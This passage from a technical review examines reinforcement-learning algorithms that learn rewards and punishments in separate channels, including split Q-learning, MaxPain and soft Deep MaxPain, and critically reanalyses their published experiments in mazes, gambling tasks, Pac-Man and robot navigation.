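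Laroche and colleagues tested the methods in Pac-Boy, a simplified maze game with up to 75 pieces of fruit worth +1 each and two randomly moving ghosts, with a reward of −10 for touching one. With γ = 0.9, the egocentric agent went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close, but with γ = 0.4 it played almost perfectly. The agnostic agent rarely ate all the fruit. The empathic agent was near-optimal with γ = 0.9, although it too had trouble with the last few pieces.

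Lowering the discount factor fixed the problem in this game, but it makes distant rewards very small. When Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, the egocentric agent could no longer reliably detect faraway fruit. The empathic agent did better, even when its noise had 100 times the variance.

The egocentric sum can also be easier to learn from few examples. In a separate test on a 5 × 5 grid, neural networks trained on 1,000 examples to predict the egocentric values performed better than networks trained to predict the true values, although a perfect network would perform much better with the true values.

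### The case for competing modules

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) argue in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* that conflict between separately trained parts can help an agent learn. They simulated an animal with four needs, such as food and water, on a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. The level of each need started at 0.5, fell by 0.004 per step, and had a target of 5. One agent used a single deep Q-network and a single reward for bringing all four needs closer to their targets. The other had a separate network for each need and chose the action with the highest total value across the networks. Each of these networks was trained as if the agent would go on to take the actions that network valued most. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters and learned during a single run of 30,000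 steps.

The single-network agent needed a carefully chosen period of random exploration at the start. The modular agent matched or outperformed the best single-network agents with almost no random moves. Dulberg and colleagues propose that this is because whenever one module determines the action, the others gain experience of places they would not have visited.

Halfway through another test, the researchers fixed one need at 20, a level neither agent had encountered. The single-network agent's control of the other three needs got worse and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent's control stayed stable.

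The reward formulas may account for part of this second result. The single-network agent's reward was the reduction in √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴), where d is a need's distance from its target, while each module's reward was the reduction in d² for its own need. The module rewards do not add up to the single reward, so the two agents had different goals. When the other needs are on target, correcting a deviation of 1 earns the single-network agent a reward of 1. When one need is stuck 15 units from its target, the same correction to another need earns √(15⁴ + 1) − 15², or about 0.002. The module for the corrected need still earns 1. The single-network agent may have lost control of its other needs mainly because it received almost no reward for correcting them.

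Both agents also used a discount factor (γ) of 0.5, because that worked best for the single-network agent. At this low value, wrong assumptions about later actions do less harm. In one of Laroche and colleagues' examples, with three pieces of fruit, the agent gets stuck only when γ is above 0.5. The experiment therefore does not show how well the modular agent would perform on tasks that require longer planning.

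Dulberg and colleagues extended the work in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), with simulations in various environments. Modular agents again explored without an added exploration rule. They also adapted better when the environment changed and coped better as the number of needs grew. Based on supporting analysis, the researchers attribute the last two advantages to the extra exploration and to more efficient representation of the task.

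These findings are compatible with the worked example, which concerns what an agent does after it has finished learning. An agent with two best-case backups keeps taking A and gets 0 each time, when it could get 3. But if y later starts to bring 8, this agent will find out immediately, whereas an agent that has correctly settled on B will not unless it explores. In a world that changes often enough, the overestimate may do more good than harm. However, the modules in these experiments represent different needs, and each learns from both improvements and setbacks, so the results support dividing an agent by need more than they support a separate channel for punishment.

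Later tests suggest that the benefit depends on the task and does not always require separate rewards. *Balancing Specialization and Centralization* (2025) compared specialised agents with a single agent in a simulated industrial process. The specialised agents learned better when every action was available, but the single agent performed comparably once the researchers blocked unsuitable actions. A simple hand-written rule remained the strongest alternative throughout.

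*Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (Staples, 2026) tested a controller with separate modules for avoiding, approaching, exploring and stabilising on a task that required finding food while avoiding obstacles and a predator. Over six runs, the modular controller's average return was −2,799, compared with −3,778 for a single recurrent network of similar size. The modular controller's standard deviation between runs was 964, about as large as the gap between the two averages. All the controllers learned from one summed reward and one value estimate, so any advantage came from the arrangement of the network and not from separate reward channels.

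In *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, Mahajan and Seymour (2025) criticise the multiple-selves work for summing Q-values. In their example, an agent makes two moves to obtain two kinds of juice, which it values equally. Going left is worth 3.5 and going right 4.5. But if the agent learns a separate value for each juice, assuming the best next move for that juice alone, the values sum to 5 in both directions, so it goes left half the time.

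They also object to using Sarsa, the remedy from 2003, when an agent's priorities change. Sarsa evaluates the agent's current behaviour, so an agent pursuing the second juice learns a value for the first juice that assumes it is not looking for it. When the first juice becomes the priority, that value is too low. In their simulations, these values kept shifting as priorities changed. Sarsa's separate values therefore add up to a correct total for the current policy, but they are less useful for a different one.

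Mahajan and Seymour propose soft Q-learning, which penalises the agent for departing from a default policy and replaces the maximum in the backup with a smoothed version. Each channel can then learn independently, and in a restricted class of decision problems the combined values give exactly the best policy for the combined reward. However, the result is exact only if the rewards are combined with a weighted softmax, a smoothed maximum, instead of being added. A softmax is a poor way to weigh a gain against a loss, though it may suit a choice between two juices. Unless the smoothing is heavy, the softmax of 10 and −12 is close to 10, so option x would be valued almost as highly as a gain of 10 with no loss.

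## Split Q-learning: two reward streams with different weights

Split Q-learning runs ordinary Q-learning twice, once on gains and once on losses, and adds four settings that control how strongly each stream affects the agent. Baihan Lin and his colleagues, mostly at Columbia University and IBM Research, wanted agents that outperform standard ones and a single model of how disorders such as Parkinson's disease and addiction change learning from reward and punishment. Each channel's updates assume that the agent will next take the action with the highest value in that channel, so in tasks with several moves the sum of the two channels can combine the results of two different courses of action.

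### The algorithm

Lin, Cecchi and colleagues (2020), in *Unified Models of Human Behavioral Agents in Bandits, Contextual Bandits and RL*, describe an agent with one table for Q+ and one for Q−, both normally starting at zero. On each move, the agent:

1. adds Q+ and Q− for every available action;
2. takes the action with the highest sum;
3. observes the next state and two outcomes, a gain r⁺ and a loss r⁻, either of which can be zero; and
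4. updates both tables for the action it took.

The updates are:

Q⁺(s, a) ← λ⁺Q⁺(s, a) + α [ w⁺r⁺ + γ max Q⁺(s′, a′) − Q⁺(s, a) ]

Q⁻(s, a) ← λ⁻Q⁻(s, a) + α [ w⁻r⁻ + γ max Q⁻(s′, a′) − Q⁻(s, a) ]

The weights w⁺ and w⁻ multiply new outcomes. The memory factors λ⁺ and λ⁻ (lambda) multiply the old value before the agent adds its correction. When all four equal 1, the standard setting, each line is an ordinary Q-learning update.

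In the experiments, the discount factor was 0.95 and the agent made a random move 5% of the time. The learning rate for the nth visit to an entry was 1/n^0.8, so it fell from 1 on the first visit to 0.16 on the tenth and 0.025 on the hundredth.

In their two-page 2019 paper, Lin and colleagues instead applied the weights in step 1, when the agent adds the two values. The agent chooses the same actions either way if the tables start at zero and the weights are positive. Multiplying every gain by w⁺ multiplies every value in the gain table by w⁺, so the best next action within that table stays the same.

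### What the memory factors do

Suppose the delivery robot has a Q+ of 0.9 for going forward in the gap, and it reaches the goal. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ⁺ = 1, Q+ rises to 0.91. With λ⁺ = 0.5, the robot first halves the old value, so Q+ becomes 0.45 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.46, a fall of almost half even though the robot succeeded.

To find where the value ends up, let T be the target, meaning the weighted outcome plus the discounted value of the next state, and suppose that T stays constant. The value stops changing when

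Q = λQ + α(T − Q), which gives Q = αT / (α + 1 − λ)

If λ is 1, Q settles at its target, T. With α = 0.1, Q settles at one sixth of T when λ = 0.5 and one tenth of T when λ = 0.1.

The shrinkage compounds over several moves because the target for one move includes the reduced value of the next. If every value settles at a sixth of its target, each extra move before a reward multiplies that reward's value by 0.95/6, or about 0.16. The agent then plans as if its discount factor were 0.16 instead of 0.95.

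The experiments used a shrinking learning rate α, and as α approaches zero, so does α/(α + 1 − λ). With λ = 0.5 and a constant target, the value is about 25% of the target after 10 visits, 5% after 100 and 1.4% after 500.

Because the agent updates an entry only when it takes that action, its values fade with repetition, not time. An action worth 10 that the agent has tried 100 times has a value of about 0.5. An action worth 5 that it has tried ten times has a value of about 1.25, so the agent picks the worse action. This is an odd model of forgetting, since people usually forget what they have not done lately. The fading also makes the agent switch between actions, which may help when rewards change but is wasteful when they don't.

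### Settings named after disorders

*Bandit Models of Human Behavior* (Bouneffouf, Rish and Cecchi, 2017) introduced seven combinations of settings for an earlier model, and the later papers kept them. Each simulated agent's settings vary slightly around these values.

| Setting | λ⁺ | w⁺ | λ⁻ | w⁻ | Intended to reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | Rewarding associations that do not fade |
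| ADHD | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | Poor storage of links between stimulus and response |
| Alzheimer's | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | Apathy and memory loss |
| Chronic pain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Weak response to reward, lasting memory of losses |
| Frontotemporal dementia | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 1 | Overeating, as an exaggerated response to reward |
| Parkinson's | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 100 | Better learning from bad outcomes than good ones when unmedicated |
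| Moderate | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | A rough stand-in for normal learning |

The clinical findings suggest which way to shift the weights in each setting, but not how far. Nothing in the Parkinson's research implies a weight of 100 instead of 3, and Bouneffouf and colleagues call the 0.5 in the moderate setting only an example. They say that they do not claim to model the disorders accurately, and that the settings would have to be learned from patient data.

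Researchers fit a model by recording each participant's choices and searching for the settings under which the model would most probably have made them. They can then check whether these settings differ between patients and healthy volunteers. For example, *Decomposition of Reinforcement Learning Deficits in Disordered Gambling via Drift Diffusion Modeling* estimated learning rates from participants' choices and examined models with separate rates for positive and negative prediction errors.

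When the settings are chosen by hand, an agent's resemblance to patients is weak evidence. An agent that multiplies its losses by 100 will avoid losses whether or not Parkinson's disease works that way.

### Random gambles

*A Story of Two Streams*, the group's main paper on split Q-learning, claims in its abstract that the algorithm and its variants "consistently outperform" Q-learning, Sarsa and double Q-learning, which keeps two estimates to avoid overvaluing actions. The claim covers simulated tasks "with particular reward distributions", a gambling task and Pac-Man. Lin (2018) reproduces the abstract in *mentalRL*, a public code repository.

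In the simulated task, the agent goes left or right, receives no reward, and then makes the only available move, which gives a random reward. The reward distribution on each side has two peaks. For example, one side might give a reward of around 10 with a probability of 30% and around −5 otherwise. Lin and colleagues randomly generated 100 such gambles, ran every agent 50 times on each, and counted how often one agent beat another.

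| Agent | Published average wins | Share of matches won | Wins against Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxPain | 55.68% | 63% | 53 of 100 |
| Q-learning | 55.05% | 62% | – |
| Sarsa | 53.41% | 60% | 45 of 100 |
| Split Q-learning, weights applied at choice | 47.98% | 54% | 46 of 100 |
| Double Q-learning | 45.20% | 51% | 38 of 100 |
| Split Q-learning, weights applied to outcomes | 40.53% | 46% | 37 of 100 |
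| Gains only | 37.75% | 43% | 35 of 100 |
| Losses only | 17.93% | 20% | 10 of 100 |

The published averages are too low, apparently because they include each agent's empty match against itself as a zero. The third column gives averages recalculated from the individual matches, and the ranking is the same. MaxPain, which learns worst-case losses, did slightly better than Q-learning. Standard split Q-learning lost to Q-learning and Sarsa by 63 to 37 and to MaxPain by 74 to 26.

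The two versions of split Q-learning should have tied, because with all weights at 1 they are the same algorithm. Both should also have tied with Q-learning, because the agent has only one real choice in this task. The updates for the two channels therefore cannot use different next actions, and the equivalence result applies.

A fair coin would give a split as uneven as 63 to 37 only about once in 80 sets of 100 tosses. An early draft of the work reported the opposite result, with split Q-learning beating Q-learning 66 to 34. The programs therefore probably differed in some way besides the separate streams, so neither result is evidence for or against separation.

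A single table can also reproduce most of the disorder settings in this task. Five of the seven have the same memory factor for gains and losses, apart from the small random variation. Adding their two updates gives a scalar agent with that memory factor and a reward of w⁺r⁺ + w⁻r⁻. In the other two, addiction and chronic pain, the two streams fade at different speeds, which a single table cannot reproduce.

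All seven agents did worse than ordinary Q-learning, which beat the addiction agent by 70 to 10 and the Alzheimer's agent by 67 to 13. The ADHD agent came close, losing 44 to 36. Each pair of scores totals 80, not 100, and the paper doesn't explain why. The addiction agent's losses fade while its gains do not, so over time it compares the two sides mainly by their gains.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

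In the Iowa Gambling Task, decks A and B lose 25 per card on average and decks C and D gain 25. Lin and colleagues ran each agent 200 times for 500 draws each, under two payoff schemes that differ only in how deck C's losses vary.

Under the first scheme, a split contextual bandit, which uses information about the current situation but doesn't plan ahead, scored highest at 1,200.76. A chronic pain version scored 1,136.38, and Q-learning scored 1,086.33. Under the second scheme, a simple single-stream agent that usually picks the deck with the highest estimated value and sometimes picks at random scored highest at 1,198.32. The chronic pain agent scored 1,155.84, and the split contextual bandit scored 1,150.22.

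These scores are hard to reconcile with the payoff table. An agent that always draws from a good deck should average 500 × 25 = 12,500. If 1,200 is in the same units, the best agent chose good decks only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random picks. Luck would then affect the scores a lot, because each draw from deck B has a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,250. If the agents drew from the four decks about equally often, each average over 200 runs would have a standard error of about 320. The gap of 114 between the split agent and Q-learning, which Lin and colleagues call significant, could then easily be due to chance.

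But if someone divided the payoffs by ten before adding them up, the expected score for perfect play would be 1,250, and the best agents were close to perfect. The gap could then be real. The early draft gave scores of about 2.7 million for the same number of draws, which is impossible as a sum of payoffs. It would be possible if the program added together the running totals from every draw, since perfect play would then average about 3.1 million.

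Over many draws, the addiction agent kept choosing the decks with larger wins, despite their larger losses. With a fixed learning rate of 0.1, its losses would count for a sixth of their size, so deck A would be worth 100 − 125/6 = 79 and deck D 50 − 25/6 = 46. The same calculation for the chronic pain agent gives −117 for deck A and −21 for deck D, so it picks deck D, the better one. An agent that almost ignores gains does well in this task because the decks with the smallest losses are also the best ones.

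A 2014 study by Hess and colleagues found that patients with chronic pain drew more often from the bad decks than from the good ones. The chronic pain agent's success is therefore a reason to doubt the setting, although Lin and colleagues, who cite the study, consider that success consistent with what is known about patients.

### Pac-Man

Pac-Man is the only one of the three tasks in which choices affect later choices, so standard split Q-learning should behave differently from Q-learning only there. The agent gets +10 for a dot, +200 for eating a frightened ghost and +500 for clearing the maze. It loses 1 on every step and 500 if a ghost catches it.

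Lin and colleagues tested the agents with fixed rewards and with three kinds of change. Every ten games, the program decided separately for each stream, with a probability of one half, whether to:

- mute it, setting all its rewards to zero;
- scale it, multiplying its rewards by 100; or
- flip it, so that gains become losses or losses become gains.

*A Story of Two Streams* reports that split Q-learning outscored Q-learning and double Q-learning in all four conditions over 1,000 games. In the unified paper, which used 200 games, Lin and colleagues describe the split agents only as competitive with their baselines. Likewise, "consistently outperform" in the first paper's abstract became "comparable performance" in the unified paper's. Both papers give the Pac-Man scores only as graphs.

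When the streams flipped, several disorder agents did better than the standard split agent. Lin and colleagues suggest that an ADHD-like tendency to switch attention quickly helps in an unstable game. A simpler explanation is the update rule. By the 100th visit to an entry, each update by the standard agent moves it only 2.5% of the way to a new target, so the agent is slow to unlearn a reward that has become a punishment. The ADHD agent discards more than 80% of the old value on every visit. A scalar agent with the same memory factor might benefit just as much, but the published comparisons do not include one.

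The effect of the settings is clearest in the chronic pain agent, which Lin recorded on video. It stays in a corner far from the ghosts, does not eat the dots next to it, and loses a point on every step until its score is very negative.

This behavior is unsurprising given the parameters. The weight of 0.5 cuts a dot's value from 10 to 5, and the memory factor reduces it to about 0.24 once the agent has made the same move 100 times. Losses keep their full value. The penalty for waiting forever is 1 per step, which adds up to 20 at a discount factor of 0.95, while the penalty for a collision is 500. The agent will therefore give up a dot worth 0.24 to avoid even a tiny increase in the risk of being caught. Lin and colleagues see this behavior as matching patients' avoidance and low motivation, but a scalar agent with a large enough collision penalty could also hide in a corner.

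### The bandit versions

Bouneffouf and colleagues' 2017 model, the first to use these settings, is a bandit algorithm, which chooses repeatedly among the same actions and does not consider future states. It modifies Thompson sampling, which counts each action's successes and failures. Before each choice, Thompson sampling draws a random estimate of each action's success rate, based on those counts, and takes the action with the highest estimate. The 2017 model multiplies the old count by a memory factor and the new result by a weight, separately for successes and failures.

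Bouneffouf and colleagues tested the model on four datasets in which the agent had to guess an item's category without seeing any of its features. With both kinds of feedback, the baseline, ordinary Thompson sampling, was wrong 56.95% of the time on average. The frontotemporal dementia setting had the lowest error, at 49.55%, but it was the best of seven settings, picked after the results were known, and was compared with a single baseline. They also state that the baseline was always inferior, but it had the lowest error of all on one dataset with negative feedback only.

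They also interpret differences between the settings as signs of the disorders. The addiction agent did worst of the seven with negative feedback only, and they suggest that this may reflect an impaired ability to learn from negative rewards. But in that test the agent never updates its count of successes, so only λ⁻ and w⁻ matter, and the addiction, frontotemporal dementia and moderate agents all have λ⁻ = 0.5 and w⁻ = 1. Even so, their errors were 62.83%, 56.03% and 52.74% respectively, and the moderate agent did best of the seven.

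The same problem affects the Parkinson's agent. When feedback is only positive, its active settings are the same as the moderate agent's, yet Bouneffouf and colleagues describe its higher error as consistent with the literature on Parkinson's disease. These differences must come from chance, the small random variation in settings, or the way the tests were run.

The unified paper added a version for contextual bandits and used the same four settings in all three types of agent. The memory factor works differently in each type, so an "Alzheimer's" agent has a different impairment in each version. In the Thompson sampling version, λ = 0.5 with a weight of 1 keeps a count from rising above about 2, so the agent never becomes certain and keeps trying alternatives. The contextual version reduces old outcomes and the amount of evidence behind them together, so its estimate becomes an average that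 favours recent experience and does not shrink towards zero as the values in split Q-learning do.

Results for the bandits were mixed. In a one-step form of the random gambles, split Thompson sampling beat ordinary Thompson sampling 48 to 32, and in the two-step form they tied. The split contextual bandit lost 71 to 9 and 74 to 6 to LinUCB, a standard method that favours actions whose value is still uncertain.

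### Comparisons with human choices

*A Story of Two Streams* plotted the agents' sequences of wins and losses on the Iowa Gambling Task alongside those of healthy volunteers. The plot shows which sequences are similar but does not estimate anyone's settings. In the 2019 paper, Lin and colleagues described their framework as a first step towards a single model of abnormal reward processing across several mental conditions.

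The group came closest to a test on human data with the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or exploit each other. In *Online Learning in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma to Mimic Human Behavior*, Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi (2020) trained bandits, contextual bandits and reinforcement learning agents, including split Q-learning, to copy human players. The only feedback an agent received during training was whether its choice matched the person's. Bandits that ignored the previous moves fitted the human data best, so the results don't particularly support split Q-learning as a model of people. The researchers also reused the seven disorder settings in simulated tournaments, again without estimating them from patients.

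Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi later predicted people's choices in games with a general-purpose network that learns from sequences of past actions (*Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks*, 2022). No independent group appears to have published a replication of the split Q-learning experiments or fitted the model to patients' choices.

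## MaxPain: learning the worst case alongside the best

Split Q-learning passes back the mildest future loss, so a danger drops out of Q− as soon as the agent has some way to avoid it. MaxPain passes back the heaviest loss instead. Elfwing and Seymour introduced it in 2017 in *Parallel reward and punishment control in humans and robots*, where they asked whether engineers have any reason to copy the brain's apparent separation of reward and punishment. Brains may have separate systems partly because neurons have trouble representing negative quantities, a problem that computers do not share. Elfwing and Seymour argue for copying the separation anyway, because best-case predictions, like those of Q-learning, do not always produce the safest behaviour. A best-case value is the return the agent would get if it made no more mistakes, but an agent that is still learning makes many.

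In *Decision-making in brains and robots*, Lee and Seymour apply the same idea to people and animals. They cite evidence that the brain's habit system tracks both best-case and worst-case actions, and suggest that the brain combines its reward and punishment systems by simple scaling.

### The two backups

MaxPain uses ordinary Q-learning for gains and replaces max with min for losses:

Q⁺(s, a) ← Q⁺(s, a) + α [ r⁺ + γ max Q⁺(s′, a′) − Q⁺(s, a) ]

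Q⁻(s, a) ← Q⁻(s, a) + α [ r⁻ + γ min Q⁻(s′, a′) − Q⁻(s, a) ]

To choose an action, the agent scales the two predictions and adds them. Each action's score is wQ⁺ + (1 − w)Q⁻, where w is the weight on gains, between 0 and 1.

Later descriptions of MaxPain do not all use the same signs. *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (Wang and Uchibe, 2024) describes MaxPain as combining Q+ with the negated punishment value. Negating that value steers the agent away from pain only if pain is represented as a positive number. If pain is negative, adding the punishment value without negating it has the same effect.

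The loss channel assumes the agent will choose the worst next action, but it averages over the random outcomes of each action. When the delivery robot goes forward in the gap, it collides one time in ten, so the channel learns an average of −0.1. Going forward is the worst next action after entering the gap, so Q− for entering is 0.9 × −0.1 = −0.09. For the corridor, Q− is 0. Both routes have a best-case gain of 0.81, so the difference in Q− favours the corridor, which is the better route. A best-case loss backup would make the routes tie, because the robot could still turn back after entering the gap, giving that route a Q− of 0 as well.

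The min backup also spreads punishment to earlier moves faster. Suppose an agent with a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9 steps off a ledge once and receives a punishment of −1, so that Q− for that step falls to −0.5. The next time the agent arrives at the ledge, the min backup uses this value, and Q− for the move that led there falls to 0.5 × 0.9 × −0.5 = −0.225. Under a max backup, Q− for that earlier move stays at zero however many times the agent falls, because the other moves from the ledge are harmless. This may be why the improvements that Elfwing and Seymour report are clearest in early exploration.

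### A route along a cliff

Suppose a wall stands between an agent and its goal. One route around the wall runs along a cliff edge and takes 5 moves, while the route around the other side takes 7. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, falling gives a punishment of 1, and either ends the run. The agent never slips, so it falls only if it chooses to step off.

With γ = 0.9, the best-case gain is 0.9⁴ = 0.656 for the edge route and 0.9⁶ = 0.531 for the detour. The first move of the edge route brings the agent to the cliff, where it could step off on its second move, so the worst-case loss is −0.9. After the first move of the detour, the agent could turn back and step off the edge on its fourth move, so the worst-case loss is −0.9³ = −0.729.

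| First move | Q+ (best case) | Q− (worst case) | Q− (best case) | MaxPain score, w = 0.5 | MaxPain score, w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the edge | 0.656 | −0.900 | 0 | −0.122 | 0.189 |
| Towards the detour | 0.531 | −0.729 | 0 | −0.099 | 0.153 |

The edge route is better by 0.125 in gains, and the detour is better by 0.171 in losses. These advantages balance when 0.125w = 0.171(1 − w), which gives w ≈ 0.58. Below that, MaxPain takes the detour. With best-case losses, the agent would take the edge route at any positive w.

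This caution lowers the agent's return by 19%. Because the agent never slips, the true value is 0.656 for the route along the edge and 0.531 for the detour, which guards against a step the agent would never choose. The detour is better only if each of the four moves along the edge carries more than about a 2% chance of a fall. An agent that used same-policy evaluation would learn this chance from its own behaviour. MaxPain's −0.9 is the same whether the agent makes random moves often or never, because it measures how close the danger is, not how likely it is.

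With equal weights, the score is half the lower limit on the total the agent could achieve, so MaxPain ranks the routes by that limit. This can make the agent wait forever. Suppose the detour is closed and the agent can either take the edge route or wait. Waiting for one move multiplies both predictions by 0.9, so at w = 0.5 it scores −0.110, against −0.122 for the edge route. The agent waits, faces the same choice on the next move, and never reaches the goal. This happens whenever the only route has a negative score, because a delay brings a negative score closer to zero.

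*Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* suggests that a separate punishment system could allow an agent to set a lower bound on losses. A weighted sum alone does not set such a bound. If the goal were worth 10, the gains would be 6.56 and 5.31, and at w = 0.5 the agent would take the edge route even though its worst-case loss would be unchanged. To enforce a firm limit, the agent needs another rule, such as rejecting every action whose worst-case loss exceeds the limit.

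This kind of caution doesn't require two channels. A single table can produce it by passing back a blend of the best and worst next values. A pure worst-case backup would be useless, because the worst case never includes reaching the goal. In the cliff example, if the worst value has a weight of 5%, the edge route is worth about 0.39 and the detour about 0.50, so a scalar agent also takes the detour. MaxPain's practical advantage is that neither of its backups depends on w. If the designer lowers w from 0.7 to 0.5, the agent switches to the detour immediately, whereas a single table would have to learn new values for a different blend.

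### The first tests

Elfwing and Seymour tested MaxPain in a grid world and in a delayed version of mountain car, a standard problem in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must rock back and forth to build up speed. They report that MaxPain performed better in both, explored and learned substantially better early on, and behaved much more safely.

MaxPain also changes the backup, so these results do not show how much the separate tables contribute. Lin and colleagues' random gambles do not show this either, because they gave the agent only one real choice.

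MaxPain also has to experience a danger before it can predict it. Constrained methods instead set an explicit limit on how much harm the agent may cause. Wang and Uchibe (2026) describe this as the difference between preventing failures and learning from them.

### Deep MaxPain

Wang, Elfwing and Uchibe replaced the tables with neural networks in Deep MaxPain, published in 2018 and extended in 2021 for robot navigation with a camera and a laser scanner. The original MaxPain combines the channels by adding two values for each action, while Deep MaxPain mixes two policies, according to Wang and Uchibe's 2024 paper. The reward-seeking policy favours actions with a high Q+, and the pain-avoiding policy favours actions with a mild Q−. The robot follows the reward-seeking policy with probability w and the pain-avoiding policy otherwise.

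The change affects what the agent does at the cliff. With w = 0.5, a weighted sum of values always sends it towards the detour, while a mixture of two policies, each always choosing the best action by its own values, sends it towards the edge half the time.

Mixing probabilities instead of values avoids one problem of scale, since probabilities always add up to 1 however large the rewards are. But the problem returns if the agent sets w itself. In the online scheme from 2021, the agent looks at its current state and compares V+, the value of its best next gain, with the size of V−, its worst next loss. Under "hard-max" weighting, the agent follows the policy with the larger number.

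In the cliff example, V+ is 0.656 at the start and V− is −0.9, so the pain-avoiding policy chooses the first move, towards the detour. It stays in control for three moves. By then the goal is closer and the cliff is further away, so V+ has risen to 0.729 and V− has shrunk to −0.656. The reward-seeking policy therefore makes the last four moves.

The scheme works only if the designer matches the size of the rewards to that of the penalties. In the robot mazes, the goal gives +5 and each collision gives −0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9 for losses, hitting the wall forever has a value of −0.5/(1 − 0.9) = −5, equal in size to the goal reward. If each collision gave −1 instead, the worst case would be −10 beside a wall and still below −5 six moves away. In a narrow maze, the reward-seeking policy might then never take control.

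In *Integrating Neural Pathways for Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Ananth (2024) credits the MaxPain architecture with faster maze navigation and better obstacle avoidance on real robots. He criticises the 2021 version because its temperature, which determines how much pain counts, is fixed, whereas people weigh pain according to what has happened before. He proposes setting the weight with a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps. The paper is a research plan and has no results yet.

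### Between the best case and the worst

Deep MaxPain worked, but it was unclear why the loss channel should learn to predict the most painful course of action when the agent then does the opposite. Wang and Uchibe investigated this in 2024 in a U-shaped 9 × 9 maze. The agent lost 0.1 each time it hit a wall, received nothing for reaching the goal, and could choose to stop.

With a best-case backup, every state had a value of 0, since an agent can always avoid walls by stopping. With a worst-case backup, the states fell into three zones by distance from a wall. The value was −1 next to a wall, the result of hitting it forever (−0.1/(1 − 0.9)), −0.9 one move farther away, and −0.81 two moves farther away. An agent that takes the action with the highest worst-case value stays away from walls, while an agent using best-case values can identify only the moves that would cause an immediate collision.

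They also had two agents learn from experience in this maze, for one run each. The best-case agent wandered at random throughout. The worst-case agent soon learned to approach the goal, but then found two safe places and stayed in them for long periods. It lost less to collisions than the best-case agent, and staying put was not a mistake because the goal was worth nothing. Staying put could be a mistake in a task with a reward to collect, as in the cliff example with the detour closed.

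The paper's main proposal, soft Deep MaxPain or softDMP, replaces max and min with a formula that moves gradually from one to the other:

value passed back = (1/η) log [ average over actions of exp(ηQ) ]

The parameter η (eta) can be positive or negative. If the agent has two next actions, one with a loss of 0 and the other with a loss of −1, the formula gives these values before discounting:

| η | Value passed back |
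|---|---|
| +∞ (max) | 0 |
| 10 | −0.07 |
| 1 | −0.38 |
| 0 (average) | −0.50 |
| −1 | −0.62 |
| −10 | −0.93 |
| −∞ (min) | −1 |

softDMP uses a positive η for gains and a negative one for losses. The formula comes from soft Q-learning, with a policy that picks every action equally often as the default from which the agent pays to depart.

Wang and Uchibe tried fifteen settings of η in a row of 21 cells with a penalty of 0.1 at each end. Negative settings spread the penalty further towards the middle, and the slope became steeper as η approached −∞. But small positive settings also lowered the values near the ends. A loss channel can therefore learn about avoidable dangers without assuming the agent will take the worst action, as long as its backup gives bad actions some weight.

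### Separate memories

A loss channel that predicts the worst course of action needs examples of bad actions, but an agent that avoids pain soon fills its memory with careful moves. Wang and Uchibe therefore gave each channel its own memory.

To sort the moves, softDMP uses a third policy, which seeks out pain. It never controls the robot. For each move, the program calculates

D = pain-seeking probability / (pain-seeking probability + reward-seeking probability)

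and puts the move into the loss channel's memory with probability D, or otherwise into the gain channel's. If the pain-seeking policy would have made a move with a probability of 0.6 and the reward-seeking policy with a probability of 0.2, the move has a 75% chance of going to the loss channel. The formula is the ideal classifier for telling the two policies' moves apart, so the program does not have to train one.

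### Soft Deep MaxPain in simulated mazes

The 2024 robot tests used a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, in three mazes: a U, a T and a set of three rooms. The robot chose among five directions. Wang and Uchibe ran each method five times in each maze and measured steps to the goal and collision rate. The single-value methods were a deep Q-network and soft Q-learning.

softDMP generally took fewer steps and had fewer collisions than Deep MaxPain, and soft Q-learning likewise improved on the deep Q-network. Separate memories usually helped. In the three-room maze they gave shorter paths, but softDMP with a single memory had fewer collisions. There the version with separate memories improved quickly at first and then got worse for a while before settling. Wang and Uchibe suggest that the loss channel overfitted, meaning that it learned the peculiarities of too few examples, once the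 robot was mainly pursuing the goal and had little new experience of danger.

The result for soft Q-learning, which has one value per action and no loss channel, weakens the case for separate channels. The agent did best in all three mazes with η = 0, which averages over the next actions as if the robot were about to move at random, and its collision avoidance was impressive in the T-maze and the three-room maze. Wang and Uchibe explain that the best-case backup ignores danger and the worst-case backup keeps the robot too close to safe places, while the average avoids both problems. As with Sarsa at the cliff, changing the backup made a single-value agent more careful.

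The comparison was also uneven because the single-value agents had a discount factor of 0.9, while the reward channel in Deep MaxPain and softDMP had 0.99. After 30 discounted steps, the goal reward of 5 is worth 0.21 at 0.9 and 3.70 at 0.99. The goal reward could therefore influence the divided agents' choices from much further away, which may explain some of their advantage in finding the goal.

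It is also unclear how much the softening contributed. With separate memories, the best settings were η = 1,000 in the U-maze and the three-room maze and 100 in the T-maze, with matching negative values for losses. With five actions, the soft formula differs from a true max or min by at most log(5)/η, or 0.0016 at η = 1,000, compared with a goal worth 5. Softening this slight matters mainly when the actions have almost equal values, as they often do early in training. Wang and Uchibe note that the ranking of the methods was sensitive to their settings.

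### Policies that shape each other

In softDMP, the two channels learn separately, and the agent combines them only when it acts. In June 2026, Wang and Uchibe proposed a method in which each channel's policy influences what the other learns. They call the version with tables klMP and the version with neural networks klDMP, after the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

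In soft Q-learning, the default policy, or prior, is fixed. In klMP, the reward-seeking policy has the pain-avoiding policy as its prior, and the pain-avoiding policy has the reward-seeking one. If a single positive η sets the strength for both, then

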